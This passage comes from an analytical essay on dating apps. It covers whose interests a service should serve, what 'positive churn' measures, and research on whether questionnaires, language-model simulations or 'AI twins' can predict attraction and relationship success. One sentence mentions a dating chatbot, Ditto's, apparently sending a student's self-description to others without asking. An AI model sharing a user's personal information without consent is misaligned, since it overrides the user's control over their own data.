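Finding a partner also differs from accepting a vampire's offer because it rarely happens at one moment. Neither a first coffee nor the dinner after it is transformative, but decades later the two people may have changed in ways they could not have imagined. Ullmann-Margalit calls it drifting when people make a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. Small steps can also be a sensible strategy if people take them knowingly. Her example is living together before deciding on marriage, which gives a foretaste of the life and of the person one would become. A first date is a small step and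 easy to reverse, so a dating service can help users find out what suits them, or it can help them drift into a big decision without noticing.

### What they would endorse on reflection

Reflection is meant to correct the other three. In Pettigrew's reading of Thaler and Sunstein's test, we ask what the person would say with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no biases or lapses of reasoning. We can ask this both before and after the choice, so that changed values don't decide the matter alone. Before the choice, Ken didn't want children and would have objected, so the steering fails the test.

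Pettigrew shows that asking twice isn't enough either. He gives two cases, with numbers for how much a person values each life.

| Case | When | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a push towards adopting passes the test. But the push leads to a life this person values at 12, while remaining child-free would have led to a life valued at 120.

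Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for them all and may favour itself, but it must give the others some weight unless their values are abhorrent. Suppose it gives itself three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. For Happy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120. Pettigrew would therefore permit the push in the happy case, provided the person's weighted values still favour it afterwards, and forbid it in the unhappy one.

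The exact weights matter much less here than the common scale. Adopting wins for Happy Parent once the future self gets more than about 3 percent of the weight, and loses for Unhappy Parent once it gets more than about 7 percent. But the sums make sense only if a parent's 128 and a child-free person's 8 measure the same thing, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make such comparisons. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a future self like a third party, when the whole difficulty is that the future self will be you.

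Another problem is how much weight to give a future self whose values are alien to one's present ones. According to an Oxford University Press blog post on major life decisions, if we discount such selves heavily, we will never choose anything that changes us much, but if we don't, we may have to serve values we now abhor. A company must also find out what weights Ken uses. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say and how they have chosen before, but he grants that many people have never set any weights. A company could then easily assume that a future Ken will be grateful.

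Even so, informed endorsement, both before and after, is the best of the four definitions of a user's interest. Clicks, stated wishes and later satisfaction are evidence about it. Much of the criticism of dating services doesn't depend on the hard cases. Neither Ken at 24 nor Ken at 34 would endorse a year of paying for an app that hid the women most likely to suit him. The problem of changing selves becomes serious when a service steers people towards a different kind of life they hadn't asked for, such as marriage or children.

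### Leaving with a partner

Nobody can survey an idealised Ken, so we need a practical substitute for his judgement. The obvious candidate is the successful exit. It matches the main aim of most users in the SSRS poll, which was to find an exclusive partner. Unlike session length, it also can't be increased just by making the app harder to stop using.

Marketing researchers also study this event, which they call "positive churn" (churn means customers leaving). In *Positive Customer Churn*, Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019) contrast customers who leave dissatisfied with those who leave because the service worked, which also happens with medical treatment and weight-loss programmes. They combined behavioural records with survey answers for 1,369 online dating customers.

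Users who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave happily and more likely to leave unhappily, according to a summary of the results in the marketing blog post *Churn Better to Whip Up Sales* (2020). Judged only by the number of messages they sent, these people would have looked like keen users. The post attributes the pattern to unrealistic expectations about the effort involved, but people who attract few replies may have to write more, so the pattern doesn't show that writing more messages causes failure.

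The survey answers were essential because usage records alone can't separate the two kinds of exit. *Hinge's "good churn" connects 50,000 dates a week*, published by the analytics software company Mixpanel, gives a hypothetical example. An app loses 20 percent of its users in a month, which looks bad until a survey finds that 70 percent of those who left did so because they had started dating someone they met there. In that case, 14 of every 100 users left happily and 6 left for other reasons.

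The number of users who leave is also a poor measure of success for people who never wanted to leave. Someone who enjoys casual dating and stays for three years may be getting what they came for. Infegy, a company that analyses social media, cites research from the Université de Picardie in which 65.3 percent of Tinder users were already married or in a relationship and only about half used the app to meet people offline. These second-hand figures are a weak basis for estimating how common such users are, but they show why a service needs to know a user's aim before it can count a success.

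The most troubling fault is that a service can raise its number of exits by getting people to settle too early. In an invented example, two services have 100 members each. The first gets 40 of them into relationships within a year, and 20 are still glad of it three years later. The second gets 30 into relationships, and 24 are still glad. The second service has more lasting successes despite having fewer exits. Waiting to count only the exits that last would partly correct this comparison. But some people stay in mediocre relationships, and they may report being satisfied because they have adapted and never met the person they would have preferred.

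When two people leave a dating app as a couple, one may also have done better than the other. Ken may leave delighted, while Mei leaves because she is tired of the app and he is kind enough. A company that records them as one happy couple is right about Ken but has only assumed that Mei is happy too. To find out, it would have to ask each of them separately.

### The interest of the person recommended

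Mei had an interest at stake well before that. Dechant's *Customer Behavior in Online Dating* describes a dating user as someone who searches for a partner, sends and receives messages, and is a customer of the platform. When Ken searches and the service puts Mei on his list, she hasn't clicked on anything, so a system that learns only from the viewer's behaviour will miss how being shown affects her.

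CoupLink's score does include the chance that she will like Ken back, but it counts only the benefit of a match, not the burden of approaches she would refuse. Suppose the service shows her to 40 men with Ken's probabilities from the earlier example, a 40 percent chance of liking her and a 30 percent chance that she likes them back. She can expect 16 likes, of which about five would become matches and the other 11 would be from men she doesn't want.

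In its 2020 report, Pew Research Center found that most online daters rated their experience as positive, but that many users, particularly younger women, reported harassment or explicit messages. A recommendation that gives one user a pleasant evening can expose another to such treatment. Hiding a woman from everyone would protect her but defeat her purpose in joining. Her interest is in being visible to people she might plausibly want to meet.

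Receiving more attention doesn't seem to make a successful exit more likely either. *Churn Better to Whip Up Sales* reports that, in the study by Dechant and colleagues, users who received many more messages than they sent were neither more nor less likely to leave happily. A service that shows popular members to more and more people may therefore be using them to keep others interested, with little benefit to the popular members.

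A service weighing one user's gain against another's loss should count both people's welfare equally and use their profiles only in ways that each could reasonably accept. Pettigrew lets a present self favour itself over its future selves, much as people may favour those closest to them, but a company choosing between Ken and Mei has no comparable reason to favour either. Ken's subscription doesn't make his evening matter more than hers. The requirement of acceptability matters because, if the service only added up gains and losses, many small pleasures for viewers could outweigh the harassment of one woman. If Ditto's chatbot described its procedure correctly, the student whose self-description it sent out without asking never had the chance to accept or refuse.

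## Predicting attraction before two people meet

Many dating companies advertise that they can find people who will "click" when they meet. Attraction in person is harder to predict than a like on a profile. The promise is also about a particular pair, so a company can't support it by showing that it knows who is attractive or who is easily attracted to others.

### Three parts of attraction

Suppose Ken and two other men, Sho and Taro, each spend a few minutes with Aya, Mei and Yui. Each man then rates his attraction to each woman from 1 to 9. The ratings are invented.

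| | Aya | Mei | Yui | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Sho | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Taro | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Her average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The overall average rating is 5. The ratings Taro gives average one point higher, so he is easier to please than Ken, while Sho is harder to please. The ratings Aya receives average two points above 5, and those Yui receives average two points below. If nothing about the particular pair mattered, we would expect a rating equal to the overall average plus the man's and the woman's differences from it. For Ken and Mei, this is 5 + 0 + 0 = 5. Ken gave Mei a 7, so the other two points are specific to this pair.

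Doing the same for every pair leaves these remainders:

| | Aya | Mei | Yui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Sho | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Taro | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Taro's 9 for Aya is the highest rating, but we would expect an 8 from an easily pleased man meeting a popular woman, so the remainder is only 1. Ken and Mei have a larger remainder. In *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022) call the rater's general tendency choosiness, the rated person's general appeal popularity, and the remainder compatibility.

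A service that had only each person's average could explain 75 percent of the variance in these nine ratings. It would recommend Aya to all three men, which is right for Sho and Taro but wrong for Ken.

### What questionnaires can predict

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested whether a questionnaire could predict each part of attraction. They used two sets of speed-dating events, with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, well-being, attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. Their answers gave 182 measures in the first study and 112 in the second. Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex, and after each one rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely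 they were to say yes.

The researchers used random forests, a method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a random selection of the people and questions. The method can find combinations that nobody thought to look for, such as anxious men being drawn to confident women. It also tests each tree on cases not used to build it.

| Part | Share of the variance in ratings | How much of that part the forests predicted | Correlation when trained on the first study and tested on the second |
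|---|---|---|---|
| Choosiness | 12–14% | 4–18% | 0.19 |
| Popularity | 23–26% | 7–27% | 0.26 |
| Compatibility | 35–36% | none | −0.06 (men), 0.02 (women) |

The remaining 27 to 28 percent was measurement error. The percentages predicted come from the paper's summary, but its detailed results give a higher range for popularity, 18 to 27 percent. Most of the models predicted compatibility less accurately than guessing the average score for every pair.

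Multiplying the shares together suggests that the questionnaires could predict roughly 7 or 8 percent of the variance in a single rating, mostly through popularity. Even that figure overstates their usefulness for recommending partners. Ken's choosiness is the same whichever woman he meets, so knowing it doesn't help to rank the women. Popularity does help, but it puts them in the same order for every man.

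Joel and colleagues tested in two ways whether the failure arose because random forests can't detect compatibility. They created artificial data in which attraction depended on combinations of the two people's traits, and the forests detected those combinations. They also gave the forests the students' impressions from just after each date, such as whether they had felt chemistry. With these impressions, the forests predicted 16 to 29 percent of the compatibility part, so that part isn't just noise.

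The questionnaires may have missed the traits that matter, or compatibility may depend on many tiny effects that only a study of many thousands of people could detect. The students were also alike in age and education. The researchers note that a more varied group might show some predictable compatibility, because 20-year-olds mostly prefer to date other 20-year-olds. But among people who are plausible partners for each other, over a hundred self-reported traits and preferences did not help predict who would especially like whom.

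### What a brief meeting adds

A first meeting provides information that the questionnaires lack. Baxter and colleagues combined three speed-dating studies that followed people over the next days and weeks. They split each person's first impressions into the three parts and tested how well each part predicted what happened later. Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an event multiply when the predictor rises by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

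| First impression | Getting in touch | Meeting up or corresponding | Later romantic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person likes most of their dates | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Most people like this date | 1.92 | 1.15 | 2.45 |
| The person especially likes this date | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.75 |

Popularity was the better predictor of wanting someone, but compatibility better predicted meeting up or staying in touch, likely because popular people can't see everyone who is interested in them. The odds of meeting up or corresponding were also 1.47 times as high when the date especially liked the person in return.

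Speed dates are an artificial setting, and many couples get to know each other over months. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (2023), Eastwick, Joel and colleagues followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks, the students reported on people they might want to date, 1,065 in all. The students' own traits predicted about 7 percent of the variance in their initial and peak interest. Their views of each person, such as how exciting they found them, predicted about 31 percent of it.

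Combining the two sets of measures added only about three percentage points, and that gain could have been due to chance. If certain kinds of people were reliably attracted to certain kinds of partners, the combination should have added more. The 31 percent is probably inflated, because students rated the person and their own interest in the same sitting, and "I find her exciting" is close to "I am interested in her". The predictions also quickly became less accurate. No model explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the students' final reports of interest, and none could usefully predict whether interest would rise or fall.

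Popularity may matter less once people know each other. Eastwick explained in a University of California article by Nikos-Rose that outsiders' ratings of the potential partners' looks did not predict which of them the students wanted. He would have expected the ratings to predict attraction well in a bar or at a speed-dating event, where people compete to be noticed. Dating apps are more like the bar, since users choose among strangers and see their photographs first.

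### Whether people like what they say they want

A service could instead ask Ken to describe his ideal partner and look for someone who fits. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 10,358 people in 43 countries. It compared each participant's ideals on 35 traits with the traits of their partner or of someone they might date, and measured how positively the participant felt about that person.

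People did evaluate partners who fitted their ideals more positively, by 0.19 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of better fit. But nearly everyone wants a partner who is kind and intelligent, so a kind and intelligent woman will fit almost any man's list. Once the researchers allowed for how well each partner fitted what people in general want, the effect fell to 0.11, or about 1 percent of the variance in evaluations. Single traits had an average effect of 0.04. If Ken says that humour matters more to him than to most men, a service can infer very little about whether he will prefer a funny woman.

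People also misjudged what they respond to. Both sexes, and women especially, underestimated how much a partner's attractiveness mattered to them. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men underestimated it. This is another reason to weigh a user's aims, such as wanting children, more heavily than the traits on their wish list.

Eastwick or Finkel worked on all the studies described so far in this section, often together, so it matters whether other researchers agree. Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter, who come from a different group, also conclude in *A Critical Review of the Literature* (2023) that attempts to predict partner choice from trait preferences have had limited success, though their review relies partly on the same studies. They suspect that the field's methods are too narrow, and recommend studying how people actually go about choosing.

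### Tests of language models

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can work with free text as well as questionnaire scores, so they might use information that a list of traits leaves out. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (2024), Matz, Peters and colleagues tested two models on 964 speed dates. The models' predictions correlated at 0.12 to 0.23 with various measures of success, and they predicted which pairs would exchange contact details about as well as human judges did. But the models used conversations from the dates, which a service doesn't have when it chooses whom to introduce.

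One way to predict attraction before two people meet is to simulate their date. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) did this using the Columbia speed-dating data, which covers 552 people who went on four-minute dates between 2002 and 2004. One language model turned each person's questionnaire into a character description. A second model played both people in an imaginary date, and an observer model then rated how compatible they seemed.

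The researchers evaluated the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure used earlier for CoupLink's models. Here it is the chance that a pair who said yes to each other gets a higher score than a pair who didn't, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The simulated dates reached 0.60. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no simulation, reached 0.61 using information available before the date, and a simple measure of similarity reached 0.54.

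Shang and colleagues used small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. They also prove that their predictions approach the best possible matching as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. The proof also assumes, among other things, that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out. It doesn't show that a questionnaire contains enough information to simulate a person that closely.

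A system can have a high AUC without being able to predict compatibility. Suppose each of the three men says yes to every woman he rated 6 or higher. This gives four yeses, one from each man to Aya and one from Ken to Mei. A system that ranks the women only by popularity gives every man the same list and uses no information about particular pairs, yet its AUC is 0.95.

The newest test does look for something beyond each person's general tendencies. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. They built an AI "twin" of each of 710 people from the person's questionnaire and excerpts from their other calls. The twins of two people then talked and rated each other. The researchers compared these ratings with the real pair's average rating of each other after their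 call. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Prediction from | Rank correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.242 |
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
| The real conversation, judged by the same model | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and each person's ratings from other calls | 0.330 |
| All of these except the real conversation, combined by a trained formula | 0.378 |

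The twins' conversation predicted liking nearly as well as the real one. It still correlated with liking (0.156) after the researchers controlled for the questionnaires and past ratings. The prediction failed completely when they substituted a conversation between two other people's twins, so the result depended on whose twins were talking.

This is the best sign so far that software can predict something about a pair before they meet, but it doesn't yet show that software can predict compatibility. Each person had only one to three past ratings, too few to measure their choosiness and popularity well, so some of the 0.156 may come from those traits. The twins were also poor at judging which of the two people liked the other more. They were right in 53 to 54 percent of pairs, which could have been luck. The researchers had already seen the outcomes when they improved the simulation, and the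 first version had reached only 0.231. In a pilot study of negotiations, the twins did much worse than the real conversations, at 0.159 compared with 0.523. People were also rating how much they liked a stranger after a chat, not whether they wanted a second date.

### What companies' own data show

The failure of questionnaires in 2017 doesn't prove that companies can't predict compatibility, because none of these researchers had a large dating company's years of swipes, messages and photographs from huge numbers of people. A company doesn't need to ask Ken whether he likes funny women if it has watched him respond to thousands of profiles. The study of AI twins gives this objection some support. Adding just a few past ratings improved considerably on the questionnaires, and Ye and colleagues expect that learning a person's taste, beyond how generously they rate, will take more ratings than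 the study had.

Companies can predict likes, as CoupLink's models show. But much of the models' accuracy could come from how popular one person is and how choosy the other is, as it does in the example with Aya, and CoupLink's published scores don't separate these effects from compatibility. A like also comes before the two people have talked.

*Polar Similars* (Levy, Markell and Cerf, 2019), co-written by someone who worked at Hinge, analysed 421 million potential pairings of Hinge users from before November 2015. It looked at a later stage, counting a pairing as successful if the two people exchanged contact details, such as phone numbers, in the app's chat. Only 0.12 percent of the pairings were successful.

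Some kinds of similarity made success more likely. The success rate was 0.23 percent for pairs who stated the same religion and 0.11 percent for other pairs. It was 0.20 percent when both people said they wanted a relationship and 0.14 percent when only one did.

The higher success rate when both users are Jewish seems to come from the pairing rather than from either person's general popularity. Jewish men paired with non-Jewish women succeeded at a rate of 0.11 percent, and Jewish women paired with non-Jewish men at 0.09 percent, both slightly below the average for all users. When both were Jewish, the rate was 0.30 percent.

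A service can therefore predict some broad kinds of compatibility in a varied population, as Joel and colleagues thought possible, but this falls far short of identifying a partner. About 23 of every 10,000 pairings with a shared religion led to an exchange of contact details, compared with 11 of every 10,000 others. Users could see each other's religion on the profile, so the figures may reflect a rule that people apply when choosing, which many could apply themselves with a filter. Hinge also favoured people with Facebook friends in common at the time, which may have brought together users who were alike in other ways.

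Levy and colleagues could not see what happened after users left the app. To show that a company can predict in-person compatibility, a study would have to record its predictions before people meet, collect both people's ratings afterwards, and remove the parts of those ratings due to choosiness and popularity. Neither the CoupLink nor the Hinge study did this.

### The effect of being told you are compatible

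Telling two people that they are compatible can change how they treat each other. OkCupid tested this on its own users, and co-founder Christian Rudder described the experiment in a July 2014 blog post, *We Experiment on Human Beings!* The site normally showed each pair a match percentage calculated from their answers to its questions. In the experiment, it told some pairs with a true score of 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match.

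When the site showed these poorly matched pairs their true score, about 10 percent of first messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. When it told them they were a 90 percent match, about 17 percent did. Among pairs who really were a 90 percent match and were told so, 20 percent did. OkCupid also told some well-matched pairs that they were a poor match, and those pairs did about as well as the poorly matched pairs with the inflated score.

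The score therefore contained some information about who would talk to whom, but a false score worked about as well as a true one. Exchanging four messages is very different from having a relationship, and the effect of suggestion may wear off once people meet. Still, the experiment shows why a service can't prove its predictions by reporting that the people it calls compatible get on well. For example, the written explanation that comes with a match from Known could itself help a first date go well. To measure how well it selects matches, a company would have to vary what it tells people separately from whom it introduces.

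### What a service can foresee

On this evidence, a service can predict who is popular, who is choosy and which two people are likely to say yes to each other's profiles. It can also use broad facts such as age, religion and the kind of relationship each person wants. This saves Ken from spending his evenings on women who will never reply. But no company or researcher has shown that a service can predict which of several plausible partners he will especially like when they meet.

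Anyone who accuses an app of hiding a better partner from Ken therefore assumes that it can identify her, an ability nobody has demonstrated. But an app can roughly predict who would like Ken back, and he could lose real opportunities if it moved those women down his list.

If services can barely predict compatibility, even a small bias can make delegating to them a bad choice. The earlier condition for delegating, *RS* > *b*², means that the bias, in standard deviations, must be smaller than the correlation between the service's prediction and what would actually suit the user. If we generously take that correlation to be the 0.156 from the AI twins, a service whose selection leaned away from Ken's interest by more than about 0.16 of a standard deviation would serve him worse than an uninformed choice from the same pool.

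## Predicting how a relationship will turn out

A service that can't predict who will attract Ken on a first date might still be able to predict whom he could live with happily. Differences in temperament, spending or plans for children hardly show in a few minutes of conversation, but they can matter over years of marriage. Some services, especially eHarmony, have advertised that they can predict long-term compatibility.

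### What predicts satisfaction in existing couples

Samantha Joel, who led the speed-dating study of questionnaires, later organised a much larger project on established couples. *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples. Both partners answered questionnaires at the start, and the laboratories followed them for 14 months on average. The researchers ran random forests on each dataset and averaged the results.

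The researchers sorted the 2,413 starting measures into two groups. One group covers a person's traits, such as their age, how depressed they are and how anxious closeness makes them. The other covers their judgments about the relationship, such as how committed they think their partner is and how often the two of them fight. The table gives the share of the variance in a person's current satisfaction that each set of answers explained.

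| Whose answers | Traits | Judgments about the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 19% | 45% |
| Their partner's | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 21% | 46% |

All the measures together explained 44 percent. Once the random forests included a person's own judgments about the relationship, adding the partner's judgments and both people's traits did not improve the predictions.

The most reliable predictors were believing that one's partner is committed, appreciating the partner, being satisfied with the sex, believing that the partner is satisfied with the relationship, and how much the couple fights. Some of these are close to satisfaction itself, since a person who feels lucky to have their partner is presumably satisfied with them. The researchers had already left out love, trust, intimacy and passion for this reason. When they removed eight more measures, including appreciation and conflict,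 the remaining judgments explained less, but traits and the partner's reports still added no more than 2 percentage points for current relationship quality and 3.5 points for quality at the end of the study.

Predictions also got worse with time. People's initial judgments explained at most 18 percent of the variance in satisfaction at the end of each study, and their traits explained at most 12 percent. No set of measures explained more than 5 percent of the variance in whether satisfaction rose or fell.

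These results are discouraging for matching because the useful predictors don't exist until the relationship begins. Before Ken and Mei meet, he can't say whether she seems committed to him or how often they fight. A service has only their traits to work with, and most of the predictive power of those traits comes from Ken's own. Like his choosiness, his traits are the same whoever he is with, so they don't help the service choose between Mei, Aya and Yui.

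Adding the partner's traits raised the figure only from 19 to 21 percent. The 21 percent already includes the effects of any combinations of the two partners' traits that the forests could detect. It probably overstates how much a dating service could predict from traits before two people meet. Life satisfaction and depression were among the best trait predictors, but people reported them during the relationship, and an unhappy relationship can make a person depressed.

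Traits may still matter a good deal. Joel and colleagues suggest that traits affect a relationship through what happens between the partners, so they add nothing to a prediction once we know how the relationship is going. In that case, Ken himself gets the best information in the weeks after he meets someone, and he has good reason to trust it over any score that came with the introduction.

### A study that predicted more from personality

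Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, got a more encouraging result. They used a pool of about 1,000 questions on personality and past experience of relationships, and measured relationship quality four years later for 192 people in Germany, 55 of whom had broken up by then. They repeatedly fitted a linear model to nine-tenths of the sample and tested it on the rest. The model explained 37 percent of the variance in an overall score that combined satisfaction, conflict, harmony and separation.

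A person's own traits alone explained 33 percent of the variation, and their partner's traits alone explained 7 percent. Using both explained the full 37 percent, but the gain over using only the person's own traits could have been due to chance. Measures of how similar the partners were added nothing. Conflict was the most useful topic tested, with answers about it explaining 25 percent alone. Answers about interests and values, which are common in dating profiles, predicted no better than guessing the average.

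The results of this study and the larger one are closer than they look, because the German score counted break-ups. People who have separated tend to rate the relationship much lower, which leaves more variance to explain. For relationship satisfaction alone, the full model explained 21 percent of the variance.

The study also has limits that matter for dating. All the participants were already in a relationship when they answered, typically one that had lasted more than three years. The questions didn't name the partner, but someone whose partner has just lied to them may answer differently about trust in general. The sample was also small, came from one country and was better educated than average. Großmann and colleagues say that before anyone applies such a model to dating, researchers should test it on people who meet after taking the questionnaire.

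Given the results of both studies, the one thing a service could still use is that some people make somewhat better partners for almost anyone. It could recommend agreeable, emotionally stable women to Ken, but it would recommend the same women to Sho and Taro, and each woman can end up with only one of the three. Among a fixed set of members, much of what one man gained this way would be lost by another.

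### What studies of couples can miss

People already in couples are a selected group. If pairs who disagree about having children tend to split up within months, few of them will appear in a study of established couples, so the disagreement will seem not to matter.

We can work out how much this could hide. Suppose some measure of fit would explain a share *R* of the variance in later satisfaction if a service paired single people at random. Existing couples vary less in fit, with a standard deviation only *u* times as large. If nothing else differs, the measure will explain this share among couples:

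*Ru*² / (*Ru*² + 1 − *R*)

With *u* at one half, a measure that would explain 9 percent of the variance among random pairs explains 2.4 percent among couples, and one that would explain 36 percent explains 12 percent. Selection could therefore hide a modest effect of matching, but a very large one would probably have shown up. Speed-dating studies avoid this problem by using strangers. They found no predictable compatibility either, but they measured attraction, not how relationships turned out.

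Another objection is that self-reports are noisy, which does lower every estimate. But the same kind of questionnaire explained 45 percent of current satisfaction, so satisfaction isn't too noisy to predict. The objection is more convincing for changes in satisfaction. Most couples change little in a year, so errors in the separate surveys, which no model can predict, could make up much of the apparent change.

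Studies that observe couples can overstate how well they predict divorce. *Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012), a long review of the industry's claims, describes a study that interviewed married couples, observed them interacting and reported 94 percent accuracy in predicting who would divorce within three years. But researchers in such studies fit their formula after they know who divorced. When two critics built a formula on half of another sample and applied it to the other half, its success in accounting for divorce fell from 65 to 21 percent. High accuracy is also easy when divorce is rare. If 7 couples in 100 divorce in a year, a researcher who predicts that none will is right 93 percent of the time.

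A dating service couldn't use this method anyway, because Ken and Mei have no shared history to observe. Simulated conversations like those of the AI twins might one day substitute for that history, but that study tested only whether they predicted how much two strangers liked each other after a call.

### What a small improvement is worth

A compatibility score that is nearly useless to one couple could still help many people on a large service. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of a service's million users find a lasting relationship within a year, and that the score raises this to 11 percent. That would be 10,000 more people in lasting relationships.

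If the company gave the score to half of its users, knowing which half a person was in would explain about 0.03 percent of the variance in who found a lasting relationship. No study of couples so far could detect an effect that small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a company would need to compare about 15,000 users who had the score with 15,000 who didn't. A large service has that many users, but a university laboratory rarely has that many participants.

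This objection is sound, so the research on couples can't show that matching is worthless. But the objection doesn't support the idea that software can pick out Ken's ideal partner, because even with the score, he would still have an 89 percent chance of not finding a lasting relationship that year.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a company changed its ranking to sell more subscriptions and the chance of a lasting relationship fell from 10 to 9 percent, 10,000 people would miss out on one. None of them could tell from their own experience. A service can therefore do a lot of damage even if it can't predict much about a particular couple.

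### Couples who met online and offline

If matching software worked well, we might expect couples who met online to be happier than other couples. The best-known evidence that they are comes from a study led by the psychologist John Cacioppo and summarised in the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*. His team analysed a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. About 6 percent of the marriages that began online had broken up, compared with 7.6 percent of the others. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 5.64 for people who met online and 5.48 for people who met offline.

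eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid Cacioppo as a scientific adviser, and another of the authors had been director of its research laboratory. Knight Science Journalism (2013) found these potential conflicts of interest at least as interesting as the results. The company had agreed before the analysis that it would not influence publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the work. These safeguards make a distorted analysis less likely, but they can't make the two groups of couples alike. People who met online were older and had higher incomes. The difference in outcomes remained after the researchers controlled for demographics, but Cacioppo acknowledged that the groups might also differ in personality or in how much they wanted a lasting marriage.

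A more recent study, however, found slightly lower satisfaction among people who met their partners online. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues surveyed 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries for *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (2025), with funding from a psychology laboratory at the University of Wrocław. Sixteen percent had met their partner online. Among people whose relationships began in 2010 or later, average satisfaction was 4.20 out of 5 for those who met online and 4.28 for those who met offline. People who met online also reported slightly less intimacy, passion and commitment. The researchers call these differences small to medium, but a difference of 0.08 on a five-point scale is very small.

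The difference remained after they adjusted for age, gender, social status and the length of the relationship. But they surveyed people only once, so they couldn't see which relationships had already ended. They also didn't measure personality, and they recruited through online panels, which miss people without internet access, nearly all of whom would have met their partners offline.

Dating itself may have changed between the two studies. Kowal and colleagues suggest that questionnaire-based websites attracted people who wanted to marry, while swiping apps encourage quick choices and more casual relationships. They also list several studies that found no difference in satisfaction, including *The demography of swiping right*, which covers Swiss couples who met between 2008 and 2018. Overall, the evidence suggests that any average difference is small and could be in either direction.

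Neither study shows whether recommendation algorithms work. In Cacioppo's survey, only about 45 percent of the people who met online had used a dating site. The others had met through services such as social networks, email and games, where no company was trying to match them for marriage. Kowal and colleagues asked only whether people had met "online" or "in a traditional way", so their online group also includes couples who met on social media.

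Comparing couples who met on dating sites with other couples would mix the algorithm's effect with several others. Dating sites give people a larger pool to choose from, and they attract people who are looking for a relationship. Some users search by hand and ignore the recommendations. Any of these could explain why a couple is happy or unhappy. To isolate the algorithm's effect, a study would have to give similar members of the same service different recommendations.

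### Claims of scientific matching

eHarmony, founded by the psychologist Neil Clark Warren, went furthest in claiming a scientific basis. When Finkel and colleagues reviewed it in 2012, new members answered about 300 questions, which the company used to measure 29 dimensions of personality, values and background. It then looked mainly for people with similar scores. A rival, Chemistry.com, sorted people into four types that it linked to hormones and brain chemicals, and asked them to compare the lengths of their index and ring fingers.

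Finkel and colleagues concluded that "no compelling evidence" showed matching algorithms to produce better relationships than other ways of pairing people. The companies had not published enough detail for others to test their methods. eHarmony's chief scientist said that outside inspection would reveal its "secret sauce" to competitors. Finkel and colleagues also found no randomised trial of any matching system. Companies had instead compared their own couples with others, who may have been less eager to marry or less able to afford the fees. Faith in the algorithm could also have made people view their matches more favourably. OkCupid later saw a similar effect on first conversations when it showed users false compatibility scores.

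The review argued that these systems were unlikely to work well even in principle. How a relationship turns out depends on the two people, how they treat each other, and what happens to them, such as unemployment, illness or infertility. A service has information about the two people before they meet, but it can't observe how they will treat each other, and neither the service nor the couple can foresee most of the events.

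eHarmony's system was based mainly on similarity, for which the evidence was also weak. Finkel and colleagues cite a study of 23,250 people in Australia, Britain and Germany, in which people's own personalities explained about 6 percent of the variance in their satisfaction and their partners' personalities explained 1 to 3 percent. Großmann and colleagues report that personality similarity added less than half a percentage point in the same study.

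Similar backgrounds are a better predictor of whether a relationship will last. In US data that the review cites, 31 percent of marriages between people of the same race or ethnicity ended within ten years, compared with 41 percent of other marriages. This doesn't show that the difference in background caused the break-ups. Background also does little to help a dating service choose among candidates, because most people already choose partners with backgrounds like their own, and thousands of candidates may share Ken's.

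The review predicted that no algorithm using only information available before two people meet would explain more than a very small part of how their relationship turns out. The results from the 43 datasets, published eight years later, fit that prediction. They aren't fully independent support, because Finkel and Eastwick worked on both projects, but the later project involved 86 researchers, who registered their analysis plans in advance.

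eHarmony also turned some applicants away, including people whose answers suggested depression. This has better support than matching by similarity, since emotional stability does predict satisfaction. It could raise the success rate among members without the company matching anyone well. The cost falls on the people it rejects, who may need help finding a partner more than most.

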